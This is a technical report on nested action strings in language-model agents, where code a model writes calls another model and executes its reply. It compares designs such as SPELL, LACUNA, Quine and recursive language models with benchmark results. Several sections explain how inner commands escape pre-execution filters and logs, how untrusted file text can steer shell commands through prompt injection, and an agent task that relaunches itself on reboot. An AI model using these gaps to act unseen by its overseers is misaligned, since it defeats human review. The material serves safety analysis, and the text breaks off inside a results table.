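# Nested action strings in language-model agents: when one function's output is run as the next instruction

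## What a nested action string is

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send an email by itself. A language-model agent combines a language model with an ordinary computer program that carries out the instructions the model writes. In the simplest arrangement, the model writes an instruction, the program executes it, and the model sees the result before writing the next one. But an instruction can also contain a call to a language model, and the program can execute the text that call returns as a second instruction. In this report, "nested action string" refers to this arrangement. It matters for safety because the second instruction does not exist when the first one starts, so a check on the first cannot examine the second.

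### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a user's own machine. A program around the model, which engineers call the harness, builds a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request. The model replies with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or an action string. An action string is text that a model writes and a program executes, such as a request to run the shell command `cat README.md` in a particular folder. The harness executes the string, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Codex sends the whole history with every query, and one request from a user can lead to hundreds of rounds.

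Three years earlier, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues had built agents on the same plan at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do unaided, and they described them in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). Their harness could run Bash or Python code, drive a text-based browser or hand a task to another agent, all on a virtual machine. A human overseer reviewed many of the actions with side effects before they went ahead. Such a review has to come before the execution step, when the harness or an interpreter runs a string as an instruction. Until then the string is only text, and the harness can log it, show it to a person or discard it.

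How much one action string can do depends on its format. Many harnesses accept only a structured record, usually in JSON, that names a tool and its arguments. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) let the model write Python instead, an approach they named CodeAct. Python code can store one tool's result in a variable, pass it to a second tool and repeat both calls for every item on a list, whereas a JSON agent needs a new action for each step. The researchers compared code, JSON and plain text on 17 models. When each task needed a single tool call, code performed best for only 8 of the models. On 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, it performed best for 12. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of those tasks with code, compared with 53.7% with plain text and 52.4% with JSON, and took about two fewer turns with code.

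Those models are long out of date, but the pattern supports Wang and colleagues' explanation that much of the gain comes from combining tools inside one action. Being able to combine tools also makes nesting easy, because once an action string is a program, it can call one function that is a language model and another that executes text.

### The build-server example

Suppose a company has an agent tidy a build server, a machine that compiles software and slowly fills up with old output files. The agent writes this action string:

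```
run(ask("Write one shell command that removes build files older than 30 days", read("notes.txt")))
```

The expression runs from the inside out. `read` fetches the contents of notes.txt, a file of remarks about the server. `ask` sends the request and the notes to a language model, which returns a line of text, perhaps this one:

```
find /srv/builds -type f -mtime +30 -delete
```

`run` passes the line to the shell, and the shell deletes the files.

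The line the agent wrote is the outer string, the first action string, whose execution calls a model. The model that `ask` reaches is the called model, which may be the agent's own model or a different, cheaper one. The `find` command that the called model returned is the inner string. There are two execution steps, one when the harness starts the outer string and another when `run` passes the inner string to the shell.

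The outer string contains an English request to delete files, but it names no folder and no deletion command, so a filter that looks for such commands finds nothing to block. If the called model had left out `-mtime +30`, the shell would have deleted every build file regardless of age, and the outer string would have been identical. The command may also be missing from the agent's record of its work, because `find` prints nothing when it deletes files this way. Unless `run` reports the command itself, the harness appends only an empty result to the prompt.

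The agent's user may not have written notes.txt. If contractors or an automatic build job can add lines to it, the file may hold untrusted text, meaning text that someone other than the user or developer could have written. The file's contents go into the called model's prompt, and that model's reply goes to the shell, so untrusted text can influence a command that runs with the agent's permissions.

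### What can happen to a result

The word "nested" already has another use in research on tool calls. *NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024) calls a sequence of calls nested when the output of one call becomes an argument of a later one. The benchmark has more than 1,800 such sequences. One of its problems asks for the radius of a circle that covers half of a square poster 3.4 feet on a side. The correct answer is a list of four calls: compute the area of the square, divide by 2, divide by pi, and take the square root. The second call refers to the output of the first through a placeholder, `$var_0.result$`, because the whole list is written before any call runs. As the calls run, their results replace the placeholders, and the last call returns 1.3564. Only values pass from one call to the next. The list already fixes the functions and their order, so no result can add a fifth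 call.

An agent can also stop and read each result. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) has a model alternate between thoughts, actions and observations. For factual questions, the actions are a Wikipedia search, a lookup within a page and a command to finish with an answer. In the paper's notation, the action at step t comes from a policy π(a_t | c_t), where the context c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t) holds every observation o and action a so far. A result leads to another action only after the model reads it and writes that action itself.

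A ReAct version of the build-server agent would call `ask` as a separate action, receive the `find` command as an observation, and then write `run("find /srv/builds -type f -mtime +30 -delete")`. The shell would run the same command as before, but this version takes one more query and puts the deletion in the first model's action string, where the harness can inspect it before the shell runs it.

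Reading a result gives the model a chance to catch a bad one, but it can still miss it. Yao and colleagues examined 50 of their agent's failures on one set of questions. They attributed 23% to searches that returned nothing useful, from which the model struggled to recover, and 47% to faulty reasoning, including runs where the model kept repeating earlier steps.

In a nested action string there is no such reading step between the called model's reply and its execution. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, gives the barest form of the arrangement in one line:

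```
self-call(prefix) := eval(complete(prefix))
```

Here `complete` has a language model continue a piece of text, and `eval` runs the continuation as a program. O'Connor built an agent in which every turn leads to the next this way, with an outer program calling a model to generate an inner program and then evaluating it. Recursive language models can also call further models from their code, but a fixed loop in the harness still starts the main agent's next turn.

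To classify an action string, a reviewer has to know what each function in it does with the text it receives, because the expression's form alone doesn't show this. `run(ask(...))` is a nested call in Basu and colleagues' sense because the output of `ask` is an argument of `run`. It is also a nested action string because `run` executes that argument. If `count_words` replaced `run`, the same reply from the same model would be harmless data.

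Delegation combines these arrangements. Some of the agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested could hand a task to a subagent, which is a called model with its own prompt, tools and loop. The first model reads the subagent's report before it acts, as in ReAct. By then, the harness has already executed shell commands that the subagent wrote. Those commands are inner strings, and the first model may never see them.

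### Borderline cases

A called model might return a database query in SQL, the standard language for such queries. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, defines an instruction in SQL as something the database engine does, and data as something stored in the database or used as a value in a query. If the harness passes the model's whole query to the engine, the query is an inner string, even if it only reads from the database. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, mentions early experiments in which prompts gave GPT-3 a table's layout and a question in English, and it often replied with usable SQL. If the developer instead wrote the query beforehand with a gap in it, as in `select * from users where username = ?`, and the model's text only fills the gap, the engine cannot interpret that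 text as an instruction, so the username is like the number in the poster problem.

A returned tool name is harder to classify. Suppose the called model replies `delete_old_builds` and the harness runs the function of that name. MITRE's *CWE-95*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives a close parallel. In its example, a script has three functions for editing a configuration file, and a web request picks one of them. The script pastes the request into a line of code and evaluates the line, so a request can introduce any kind of code. It could instead compare the request with the three names and call the function that matches.

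With the comparison, every instruction that can run existed before the request arrived, and the text only chooses among them. A tool name that the harness checks against a fixed list is also just a choice, so it seems best to leave it outside the definition. If the called model also fills in free arguments, such as the folder to delete, it has written a tool call, which is an inner string. A choice outside the definition can still do harm if the list includes a drastic action, because untrusted text can influence which action is chosen.

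An inner string can run long after it is written and still meet the definition, though the delay matters a good deal to anyone supervising the agent. Suppose the outer string saves the called model's command to a file, and a scheduler runs the file at three in the morning. The command is an inner string even though it runs hours later, possibly when no agent is running. A script that the first model wrote out in full is not an inner string, because its text was readable in the action string that saved it.

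One of Kinniment and colleagues' tasks combines the two. The agent had to write a script that starts the agent again whenever the virtual machine restarts. A reviewer can read the whole script in advance, but running it calls a model, and the harness executes what that model writes. The saved script is therefore an outer string that runs on reboot.

### eval, injection and sandboxes

`eval`, short for "evaluate", is a function in many programming languages that takes a string and runs it as code. In Python, if x is 1, `eval("x + 1")` gives 2. Unix shells also have an `eval` command, and `run` in the build-server example does the same job.

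Code injection is an attack in which outside data containing code reaches such a function. In another of MITRE's examples, a script prompts the user for a list of numbers and uses `eval` to turn the reply into a list. If the user types code instead, the script executes it. MITRE advises rewriting the program without `eval` where possible, and otherwise accepting only input that strictly fits a specification. It rates the weakness as often prevalent in AI and machine-learning technology, and its list of real cases includes a framework for language-model applications in which a crafted response from a hosting provider could reach `eval`.

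The first part of this advice is of little use for nested action strings. Running the reply as code is a mistake in the number script but the purpose of `run(ask(...))`, so a rule that removes code from the reply leaves nothing to run. One can still restrict which commands are acceptable, but that check has to happen after the called model replies and before the shell runs the command.

Prompt injection is untrusted text that a model obeys as an instruction, although the developer supplied it only as something to read. It targets the model rather than the interpreter, which is the target of code injection. Willison proposed the name in September 2022, the day after Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3 would abandon a translation if the sentence to be translated contained an instruction to do so. Willison later credited the online user @himbodhisattva with coining the name that May. David C gives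 the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. Security engineers call this form indirect because the attacker has no direct access to the system and only writes something that the system will later process.

Willison at first hoped that language models could take instructions and data in separate slots, as a parameterized SQL query does, but by April 2023 he considered this extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models then available. David C explains that a database engine processes instructions and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can lower the risk by marking the data or training a model to give it less weight, but David C thinks there may never be a complete fix.

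In the build-server example, one kind of injection leads to the other. A sentence planted in notes.txt is a prompt injection if the called model follows it, and the command the model then writes runs in the shell just as injected code would. The attacker doesn't need a stray quotation mark or other syntax trick, because the called model writes a well-formed command.

A sandbox limits what a command can reach once it runs. The *Sandbox* page in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as a restricted environment that keeps software from using any system resources except those it is authorised to use. Usually the file system or the network is off limits. A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. In Codex, Bolin notes, it applies to the built-in shell tool, while tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. A sandbox also has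 to allow the actions a task requires. The build-server agent needs permission to delete files in the build folder, so a sandbox that allows the right `find` command will also allow a wrong one that empties the folder.

### From Lisp to agents that write code

Running text as a program is nearly as old as high-level programming languages. McCarthy (1979), in *History of Lisp*, recounts how `eval` came about in Lisp, a language whose implementation began in 1958. McCarthy wanted to show in a paper that Lisp described computation more neatly than Turing machines do, and so wrote a universal function that computes the value of any Lisp expression. The function required a notation for Lisp programs as Lisp data, which McCarthy did not expect anyone to program in. S. R. Russell noticed that the function could serve as an interpreter and coded it by hand. A Lisp program could now build another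 program as a list and run it. O'Connor's agent writes in SPELL, which is a Lisp dialect because that makes it easy for a program to edit its own source code. Conventional programs that build and run code follow rules a programmer wrote, whereas agents use a language model in place of those rules. By 2023 Kinniment and colleagues' agents could delegate to subagents, in 2024 CodeAct made the action itself a program, and in O'Connor's 2026 design the harness has no fixed loop and just evaluates what the model writes.

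## How executing one string produces the next

Every nested action string goes through the same few steps. The harness sends the called model a prompt, the model returns text, a parser turns the text into something an interpreter can run, the interpreter runs it, and the result goes back to whatever made the call. In the build-server example, the prompt held a request and the contents of notes.txt, the shell parsed and ran the returned text, and the result was empty. Agent designs implement these steps differently, and the differences determine what the inner string can read and change, and whether the first model ever receives it as input.

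### The self-call

O'Connor's rule, `self-call(prefix) := eval(complete(prefix))`, puts all of these steps on one line. In SPELL the prefix is the beginning of a program, and a function named `!llm-self` makes the call. Without its error handling, and rewritten in Python style, the function looks like this:

```
def llm_self(prefix):
    response = call_llm(prefix)
    completion = prefix + response
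    result = spell_eval(completion, {})
    return result["ok"]
```

The called model receives an unfinished program and returns the rest of it. The harness joins the two pieces and evaluates the whole program. The empty braces mean the program starts without any variables from the code that called it. The program returns its final value to that code.

A SPELL agent's first turn comes from a short starting program that contains the user's request and one self-call, which calls the model. The model writes a new program, which runs inside the one that made the call. The calling program waits for the new program's value. If the new program contains another self-call, the agent gets another turn. Otherwise, the new program returns its value and the agent stops.

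Everything the model returns has to be code. In O'Connor's main experiments, the model sent its code as the input to a single tool call, and its standing instructions included a warning that ordinary prose would cause a parse error. Some models also produce hidden reasoning, which never enters the program and so doesn't reach later turns. The model can carry a thought forward only by writing it into the program as a string.

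### Receiving a reply in LLMbda

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, split the self-call into smaller operations. Their language, LLMbda, extends the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which functions do nearly all the work. The core of its syntax fits on one line:

```
e ::= x | λx.e | e₁ e₂ | send e | recv | fork e | clear
```

An expression e is a variable, a function, a function applied to an argument, or one of four operations on a conversation. The conversation is a list of messages that the program carries from step to step. `send e` evaluates e, converts the value to text and adds it to the list. `recv` gets the model's reply and runs it:

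```
recv, with conversation c:
    sample a response r from the model, given c
    parse r into an expression e_r
    evaluate e_r, with r added to the conversation
```

The shorthand `@e` sends e and then receives. The other two operations control a called model's context. `fork e` saves the conversation, evaluates e, and then restores the saved copy, while `clear` empties the conversation. One example program explains the format of UK postcodes once and then forks for each of three short requests, so each request's context includes the explanation but not the other addresses. A `clear` inside a fork gives the called model a blank conversation and leaves the main one intact.

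The parser in Garby and colleagues' interpreter returns either `[true, value]` or `[false, error message]`. If the model returned a function, the value is that function, and nothing in its body runs until the program applies it to an argument. The program can therefore test or reject the function before executing it. If the function contains `@`, applying it calls the model again.

One of the paper's programs asks for a factorial function and sends any parser error back to the model, for up to five rounds. In the printed run, GPT-5.2 returned valid syntax on the third round:

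```
λf.λn. (if (n == 0) then 1 else (n * (f (n - 1))))
```

The function as printed takes another function, f, as its first argument, and computes factorials only once the program passes it to itself. The parser accepted it because a parser checks only that an expression is well formed. For this reason, another of the paper's programs runs generated functions on test cases.

The formal rules also keep a list of the responses sampled during a run, with their joint probability. The starting program and that list determine everything else in the run. A harness that logs every reply from a called model therefore keeps most of what an investigator needs to reconstruct which code ran. With real tools, it would also have to log their outputs, since a web page or folder may change before the investigation.

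A label records where a value came from or how secret it is. Parsed code also runs under the label of the conversation that produced it, and the paper's security theorem depends on this.

### The agentic machine

O'Connor also works out how much control a model has over what happens next when the harness evaluates its text. O'Connor describes an agent abstractly as an agentic machine, written (S, p, h). S is the set of states, and each state holds everything the harness keeps while it waits for the model. The prompt function p maps each state to the prompt the model sees. The harness function h takes a state and the model's completion and returns the next state, unless the program halts or runs forever without reaching another model call. Both functions are deterministic, so any randomness comes from the model.

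O'Connor's appendix includes an example in which the state a and the completion b are each 0 or 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. If h(a, b) = a + b, the model can reach either state from either state by choosing b. If h(a, b) = ab, the model can reach either state from 1 but can never leave 0. If h(a, b) = a, the completion has no effect on the next state.

A ReAct agent is a less extreme case. The model's completion determines each action, but the harness adds every completion to the history, so every later state includes the earlier history.

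The theorem concerns a machine whose states are programs paused at a model call. One state is the program `let c = lm q in eval c`, which sends the prompt q to the model and evaluates the completion c. From this state, a single completion can take the machine to any state. To prove this, O'Connor takes an arbitrary paused program β, whose source text is a legal completion. If the model returns that text, `eval` turns it back into β, and the machine is then paused at β's model call.

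The formal definition is slightly weaker than this and only requires that the model be able to reach a faithful copy of each state. A faithful copy shows the same prompts and responds to every completion in the corresponding way, so a model could not tell it from the original.

A model in this position can therefore install any computable agent loop, including ReAct, by writing it as a program. It can even install a loop that prevents it from choosing a different one in later turns. As O'Connor acknowledges, a developer could put any of the same programs in the harness, so the design lets the model write the loop instead of the developer but adds no new kinds of loop.

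The theorem covers what a completion could do, but in O'Connor's benchmark runs models mostly wrote a plain loop with one self-call per turn. The evaluator in the proof can only make model calls, with no access to files or a network, so a completion can determine prompts and control flow but not permissions. This still matters for safety because, if the model writes the loop, its program can leave out a reminder that the developer relies on the harness to add to every prompt. Safeguards therefore have to be somewhere the program cannot rewrite them, such as in the functions the harness provides.

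### Who runs the loop

Three other designs divide the work between harness and model differently. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a design for documents too long for a model to read at once. The harness stores the document in a Python variable, and the model writes code to search it, split it and send pieces to other models. In *Quine* (Ke, 2026), every agent is an ordinary operating-system process that can start further agents. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts the model call inside a Scala program, at the point where the program needs a value.

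| Design | Who runs the loop | What the called model receives | What the computer executes | Where the result goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive language model | The harness, with one loop per agent | A short description of the text in a variable | Python code in a lasting session | A variable in the caller's session |
| SPELL | The program the model wrote | An unfinished program | The whole completed program | The calling program |
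| Quine | A host program, one per agent | A mission and access to an input stream | Shell commands and process operations | An output stream and an exit status |
| LACUNA | Code the model wrote | A task, a type and the surrounding source code | A piece of Scala code | The place in the program where the call stood |

Zhang and colleagues give their loop as an algorithm, which in simplified form runs as follows:

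```
state = start_session(context=document, functions=[sub_call])
history = [describe(state)]
while True:
    code = model(history)
    state, printed = execute(state, code)
    history += [code, describe(printed)]
    if "Final" in state:
        return state["Final"]
```

The first model, which the paper calls the root, gets only the document's length, a short extract from the beginning and instructions for reading more. The harness also shortens whatever the code prints before adding it to the history. Variables last from one round to the next, so the code can collect thousands of replies from the models it calls without the root reading any of them.

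Because `sub_call` is a function inside the session, the root can put it in a loop. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with a harness that offers "ask another model" as a separate action, where the root has to write out each request. A few lines of code can call the function once for every paragraph in a document, or for every pair of paragraphs. The number of calls then depends on the data, so a reviewer can't determine it from the action string alone.

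### Text or another loop

Recursive language models have two kinds of sub-call, `llm_query` and `rlm_query`, and only `rlm_query` creates inner strings. `llm_query(prompt)` sends a prompt to a model and returns the reply as text. The code can store that text in a variable, count its words or pass it to another model, but the text never runs. `rlm_query(context, query)` starts a complete copy of the loop above, with its own Python session. The model in that loop writes code, the harness executes it, and only the final answer comes back to the caller's variable.

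Suppose the root writes `answer = llm_query("Which of these log lines report a failed build?" + lines)`. If the reply is wrong, the contents of `answer` are wrong. If the root instead writes `answer = rlm_query(lines, "Which of these report a failed build?")`, the called model may run any number of programs before it answers, but `answer` still holds text, and it's impossible to tell from that text which function was called.

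A setting called maximum recursion depth determines which calls can start loops. At 0, the root can't call other models. At 1, which Zhang and colleagues used by default, the root can make only plain calls. At 2 or more, it can also start further loops, and once a chain reaches the limit, `rlm_query` behaves like `llm_query`. The same line of code can therefore produce inner strings at one level and harmless text at the next, so a reviewer needs to know the setting and the current depth as well as the code.

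The reply from `llm_query` would still become an inner string if the surrounding code passed it to Python's `exec`, which runs a string as code.

### Agents as processes

Each Quine agent consists of a host program that runs locally and a language model that the host queries over the network. The host gives the model four tools with names from Unix. `sh` runs a shell command, `fork` starts a child agent with a new mission, `exec` replaces the running process with a fresh one, and `exit` ends the process with a number that signals success or failure. Unless the model specifies otherwise, `exec` restarts the agent with the same mission and an empty conversation, so a long task can continue after the model's context fills up.

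A new agent gets its mission as a command-line argument, which the host places in the system prompt, the part of the prompt for standing instructions. Input data arrives separately; the host mentions it in the user message, and the model reads it with shell commands. The model sees what those commands print, but anything meant for the agent's caller has to go to a separate output channel. A child agent also gets a copy of its parent's environment variables, short named settings that the operating system keeps for each process. Ke's account is less clear about whether the child inherits the parent's conversation. One passage lists the conversation as inherited, but a diagram shows the child's context starting empty.

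The `fork` tool is not the only way to start a child. Quine is an ordinary executable file, so a model can use `sh` to run a command such as this one:

```
./quine "List the build folders that no project uses" < notes.txt
```

The parent's host runs this like any other shell command. The command starts a second host with its own loop, whose model writes shell commands that the second host executes. The parent's command is an outer string, and the child's commands are inner strings. Ke treats this nesting as a natural consequence of making agents behave like other Unix programs. A reviewer who relies on a log of `fork` calls can therefore miss some of the children.

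Unix pipes can also join several agents, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. In Ke's example, the first agent lists the components that a code change touches, the second assesses the risk of each change, and the third writes a checklist for reviewers. Each agent receives the previous agent's text as data and its own mission from the command line. That text can influence the commands the next agent writes, but it is not an inner string.

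### Filling a gap in a program

LACUNA's basic operation is `agent[T](task)`, where `task` is a request in English and `T` is the type of value that the program needs, such as a number or a list of file names. A program for the build server might contain this line:

```
val old: List[String] = agent("find the build files older than 30 days")
```

When execution reaches the line, the harness sends the called model the task, the type `List[String]`, the source code around the call with the gap marked, and a list of the available variables and their types. The model returns Scala code. The harness inserts the code into the gap and recompiles the result, which includes checking that the code produces a value of the right type. If the code compiles, it runs in the same process as the rest of the program, and its value becomes `old`.

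The returned code can contain further `agent` calls, which receive more context than the first call did because that context now includes the code the model wrote in response to the first call. A snippet that ends with another `agent` call for the same task reproduces a ReAct loop. The agent has no fixed loop around it and no built-in limit on nested calls, but the runtime counts the depth and developers can set a cap. A call that exceeds the cap fails with an exception.

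In both SPELL and LACUNA, model-written code determines whether to call a model again. In SPELL, that code is part of a program whose text is also the record of the agent's earlier turns, while in LACUNA it fills a gap in a program that a developer or a previously called model has already written.

### When the reply is not a program

Called models sometimes return prose or broken code, so a harness needs a rule for handling such replies. *IACT* (Lu, 2025), a white paper on the architecture of a commercial agent system, describes an interpreter that scans each reply for known action patterns. If the reply triggers no action, the interpreter passes it to the caller as a message. The model therefore doesn't have to declare whether it is acting or talking, but a misspelled action could presumably be passed on as a message too.

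In the other designs, the model gets another attempt after a failure. LACUNA adds the compiler's error messages to the prompt and requests a new snippet, up to a set number of attempts. In SPELL, if the text doesn't parse, the harness puts it inside a new program as a string, so that the model can see it and try again. If the program parses but its final action fails, the harness adds the error message and lets the model write a replacement for that action.

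SPELL also makes one kind of repair without calling the model. Functions belong to named groups, and models often leave out the group name, writing `trim` where the language requires `strings/trim`. If only one available function matches, the harness corrects the name and evaluates the program again. The program that runs then differs from the text the model returned, so an accurate log has to record the repaired version.

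### Replayed actions

An agent that uses a program's text as its memory can rerun old code on every turn, a fault that ordinary agents don't have. O'Connor illustrates this with a program that reads a file, adds the contents to its own source code and passes the result to the model as the next prefix. The model adds new lines, and the harness evaluates the completed program from the top. The program reads the file and passes its source to the model again, which starts another turn that does the same, so the new lines never run. If the old code had sent an email or made a payment, each turn would repeat that action.

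SPELL prevents this by letting only the last expression of a program act on the outside world. A normal program has this shape:

```
(quine completion (eval (do
    ordinary computation
    '(final action))))
```

The code inside `do` can calculate, but calling a tool or model there raises an error. The quotation mark before the final action makes the interpreter treat the action as data. `do` returns this data, which O'Connor calls the trailing expression, and `eval` then runs it with tools and self-calls available. The outer `quine`, which is unrelated to Ke's system, gives the program a copy of its own source code, named `completion`, which it can pass to the next turn.

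When the next model adds a new action at the end, the old one stays in the text as a quoted expression. The model can read it, but nothing passes it to `eval` because it is no longer last. O'Connor considered an interpreter that would track which expressions had already run, but rejected it because the behaviour should follow from the program's structure and not from a hidden record. A single trailing expression can contain many tool calls, so running only the last expression doesn't limit an agent to one small action per turn.

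The remedy stops old code from running again by accident, but a model can still write the same action twice. An action can also be repeated when an expression fails partway. Suppose the trailing expression sends an email and then tries to read a file that doesn't exist. SPELL then prompts the model to rewrite the expression, but the email has already been sent, and a rewrite that keeps the email step would send it again.

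Garby and colleagues handle failed attempts in simulation. Their test agent, Randori, first runs its generated code in a simulated world and corrects the code until it runs without errors. It runs the code on the real state only after that, so a repair doesn't repeat a real action. They tested this on banking tasks, where they could write all eleven tools as functions on a simulated account and a small file system. A realistic simulation for arbitrary shell commands would be much harder to build.

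The harnesses for recursive language models and Quine keep earlier code in the conversation as text and execute only what the model has just written, so they don't replay old turns.

### Inner code changing outer variables

The other fault comes from running one program inside another. Suppose an outer program sets `folder` to `/srv/builds/old`, calls a model to write a summary of the notes, and then deletes everything in `folder`. The called model's program also uses the name `folder`, and sets it to `/srv/builds`. If the two programs share variables, the outer program then deletes everything in `/srv/builds` instead. Neither program contains a mistake when read alone, and the outer one was complete before the inner one existed.

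SPELL gives each completed program a fresh environment, so the inner program can't read or change the outer program's variables. Anything the inner program needs has to be in the prefix as source code, and it returns only its value. This makes SPELL somewhat less flexible. Many languages have closures, which are functions that keep the variables they had access to when they were created. SPELL leaves them out because a closure could pass from one turn to the next only if the program wrote out all those variables as text.

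Fresh environments protect variables but not files. If the inner program deletes `/srv/builds`, the folder is gone for the outer program too. Quine has the same limit because its parent and child processes have separate memory and separate copies of the environment variables, but share a file system by default. In a recursive language model, a loop that `rlm_query` starts has its own session, while successive rounds of the same loop share one by design.

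In LACUNA, by contrast, a snippet can read and change the variables around it, as if a developer had typed it there. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a program sets a variable `balance` to 100, and an `agent` call asks the model to subtract 50 from it. This is useful when the task is to update something, and the model doesn't have to pass every value in and out as text. But in the example of the two folders, LACUNA's snippet could assign a new value to `folder` if the outer program had made it changeable. The type check would allow this because both values are strings.

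### The build server in SPELL

The original outer string, `run(ask(..., read("notes.txt")))`, translates almost word for word into SPELL. The agent's first turn could end with this trailing expression:

```
'(!call-now out
    (io/sh
      (leaf-llm
        (str "Write one shell command that removes build files "
             "older than 30 days. Notes: "
             (io/slurp "notes.txt")))))
```

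The harness parses the program, computes everything before this expression, and passes the expression to `eval`. `io/slurp` reads the notes, and `str` joins them to the request. `leaf-llm`, SPELL's plain sub-call, sends a prompt to the same model and returns text. The called model can't use tools or write SPELL code that runs. It replies with the `find` command, which `leaf-llm` passes to `io/sh`.

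Here the text becomes an inner string. SPELL never parses it, because `io/sh` sends it straight to the shell, which has its own syntax and environment. Fresh variables and quoted expressions have no effect there. The shell deletes the files with whatever permissions the SPELL process has. If the user had not given the agent `io/sh`, the call would have failed before any command reached the shell.

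`!call-now` then adds the result to the program's source code and calls the model for another turn. The model sees its own earlier expression, followed by a new line:

```
(def out {:exit 0 :out "" :err ""})
```

An exit status of 0 means the command succeeded, and the two empty strings mean it printed nothing. The harness evaluates the extended program from the top, but the old expression is no longer last, so evaluating it doesn't request a new command or repeat the deletion. The model can finish by returning a sentence such as "Old build files removed." As in the original version, the record doesn't include the `find` command.

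A small change would add it. `!call-now` accepts several names at once, and later ones can use the values of earlier ones:

```
'(!call-now cmd (leaf-llm "...")
            out (io/sh cmd))
```

Now the next turn's program contains the text of `cmd` as well as the result. The model, or a person reading the log, can see the command, but only after the shell has run it. For either to see it beforehand, the agent would have to end its turn after the first pair and call `io/sh` in the next turn.

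## How far a chain runs, what it gains and what it costs

The SPELL agent needs one extra turn to show the `find` command to a person before running it. Nesting saves that turn, but this matters little on such a small job. The case for nesting is stronger when the work is too large for one model call, because each called model can take a piece and divide it further. How well this works depends on the task and the model, and each extra level can multiply the number of strings that run.

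### Scores and costs by depth

Zhang and colleagues tested recursive language models with GPT-5 as the root and the cheaper GPT-5-mini as the called model. They varied the maximum depth from 0 to 3, allowing plain calls from depth 1 and inner strings from depth 2.

All four sets of tasks have long inputs. OOLONG consists of questions about a list of 131,000 tokens, and each answer depends on labelling nearly every entry. OOLONG-Pairs has a shorter list, but its questions are about pairs of entries, so the work grows with the square of the list's length. In BrowseComp-Plus, the information needed for each answer is spread across several of 1,000 documents. CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about a code repository. The table gives scores in percent, with the average cost per task in brackets.

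| Maximum depth | OOLONG-Pairs | OOLONG | BrowseComp-Plus | CodeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.9 ($0.69) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 58.0 ($0.18) |
| 1 | 58.0 ($0.33) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 62.0 ($0.11) |
| 2 | 65.5 ($0.33) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 66.0 ($0.15) |
| 3 | 76.0 ($0.39) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.15) |

GPT-5 on its own scored 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, although the list fits easily into its context window. Storing the list in a variable and letting the model write code raised the score to 43.9 without any model calling another. Plain calls between models added 14 points, and the two levels with inner strings added 18 more. Those last 18 points equal fewer than four questions, because the set has only 20.

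On the other tasks, inner strings made little difference. OOLONG and BrowseComp-Plus barely improved after depth 1. CodeQA peaked at depth 2, then fell back to its depth-0 score, perhaps because each question concerns a fixed number of files and leaves little for a third level to divide. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus and 64.0 on CodeQA when it received the input as a file, but only 4.8 on OOLONG-Pairs.

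Average cost didn't rise steadily with depth, but some runs were very expensive. At depth 2, an OOLONG task cost $1.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $3.25. Zhang and colleagues found that the median run cost less than a direct query to GPT-5, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the mean.

Extra depth often harmed results with Qwen3-Coder, a model that made many more syntax errors. Its CodeQA score fell at every level, from 66.0 to 44.0, while the average cost rose from $0.18 to $1.65. Zhang and colleagues explain that the called models made the same errors once they had loops of their own. The BrowseComp-Plus score, however, rose from 44.7 at depth 1 to 68.0 at depth 2. Qwen3-Coder also needed a line in its prompt warning against too many calls, because without it the model made thousands for basic tasks.

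### Training a model to divide its work

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, tested whether training recursive language models only on short tasks also improves their performance on longer ones. They reasoned that a called model receives only a short, familiar piece of a long task. A root model that has learned to split a short list into batches can run the same code on a much longer list by making more calls. Much of the improvement from training carried over to tasks 2 to 64 times longer. The same model without a harness improved less on the longer tasks.

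Training on short tasks helped less on harder benchmarks. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 design artificial practice tasks and trained Qwen3.8-27B on about 9,500 selected runs. The resulting model, RLM-27B, averaged 58.5 on eight benchmarks, compared with 46.1 for the original model in the same harness, and used about half as many tokens. It called other models in 97% of its runs, up from 43%.

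Those runs used depth 1, but a further experiment involved inner strings. It used random chains of four tasks, drawn from 87 that RLM-27B almost always solved. Solving one task revealed the next. RLM-27B worked through each chain in a single loop and finished 55.2% of the chains. It solved 97.5% of single tasks, which would give about 90% for four in a row if position made no difference, so the growing history evidently hurt its performance.

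The model could instead solve one task and start a fresh loop for the rest. A hint to do this lowered the share of finished chains to 47.2%, while training on examples of this recursion raised it to 77.5%. Qwen3.8-27B, without the earlier training, finished 19.3% of the chains in a single loop and did worse with either the hint or the recursion examples. Recursion therefore helped only a model that could already solve the separate tasks and had been trained to hand the rest to a new loop.

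### SPELL on coding tasks

Because SPELL programs run inside one another, any run of several turns is a nested chain. O'Connor compared a SPELL agent with two harnesses with fixed loops, Codex CLI and the simpler mini-swe-agent, which has only a shell tool. All three used GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort. They were tested on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from Python projects.

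| Benchmark | SPELL | Codex CLI | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
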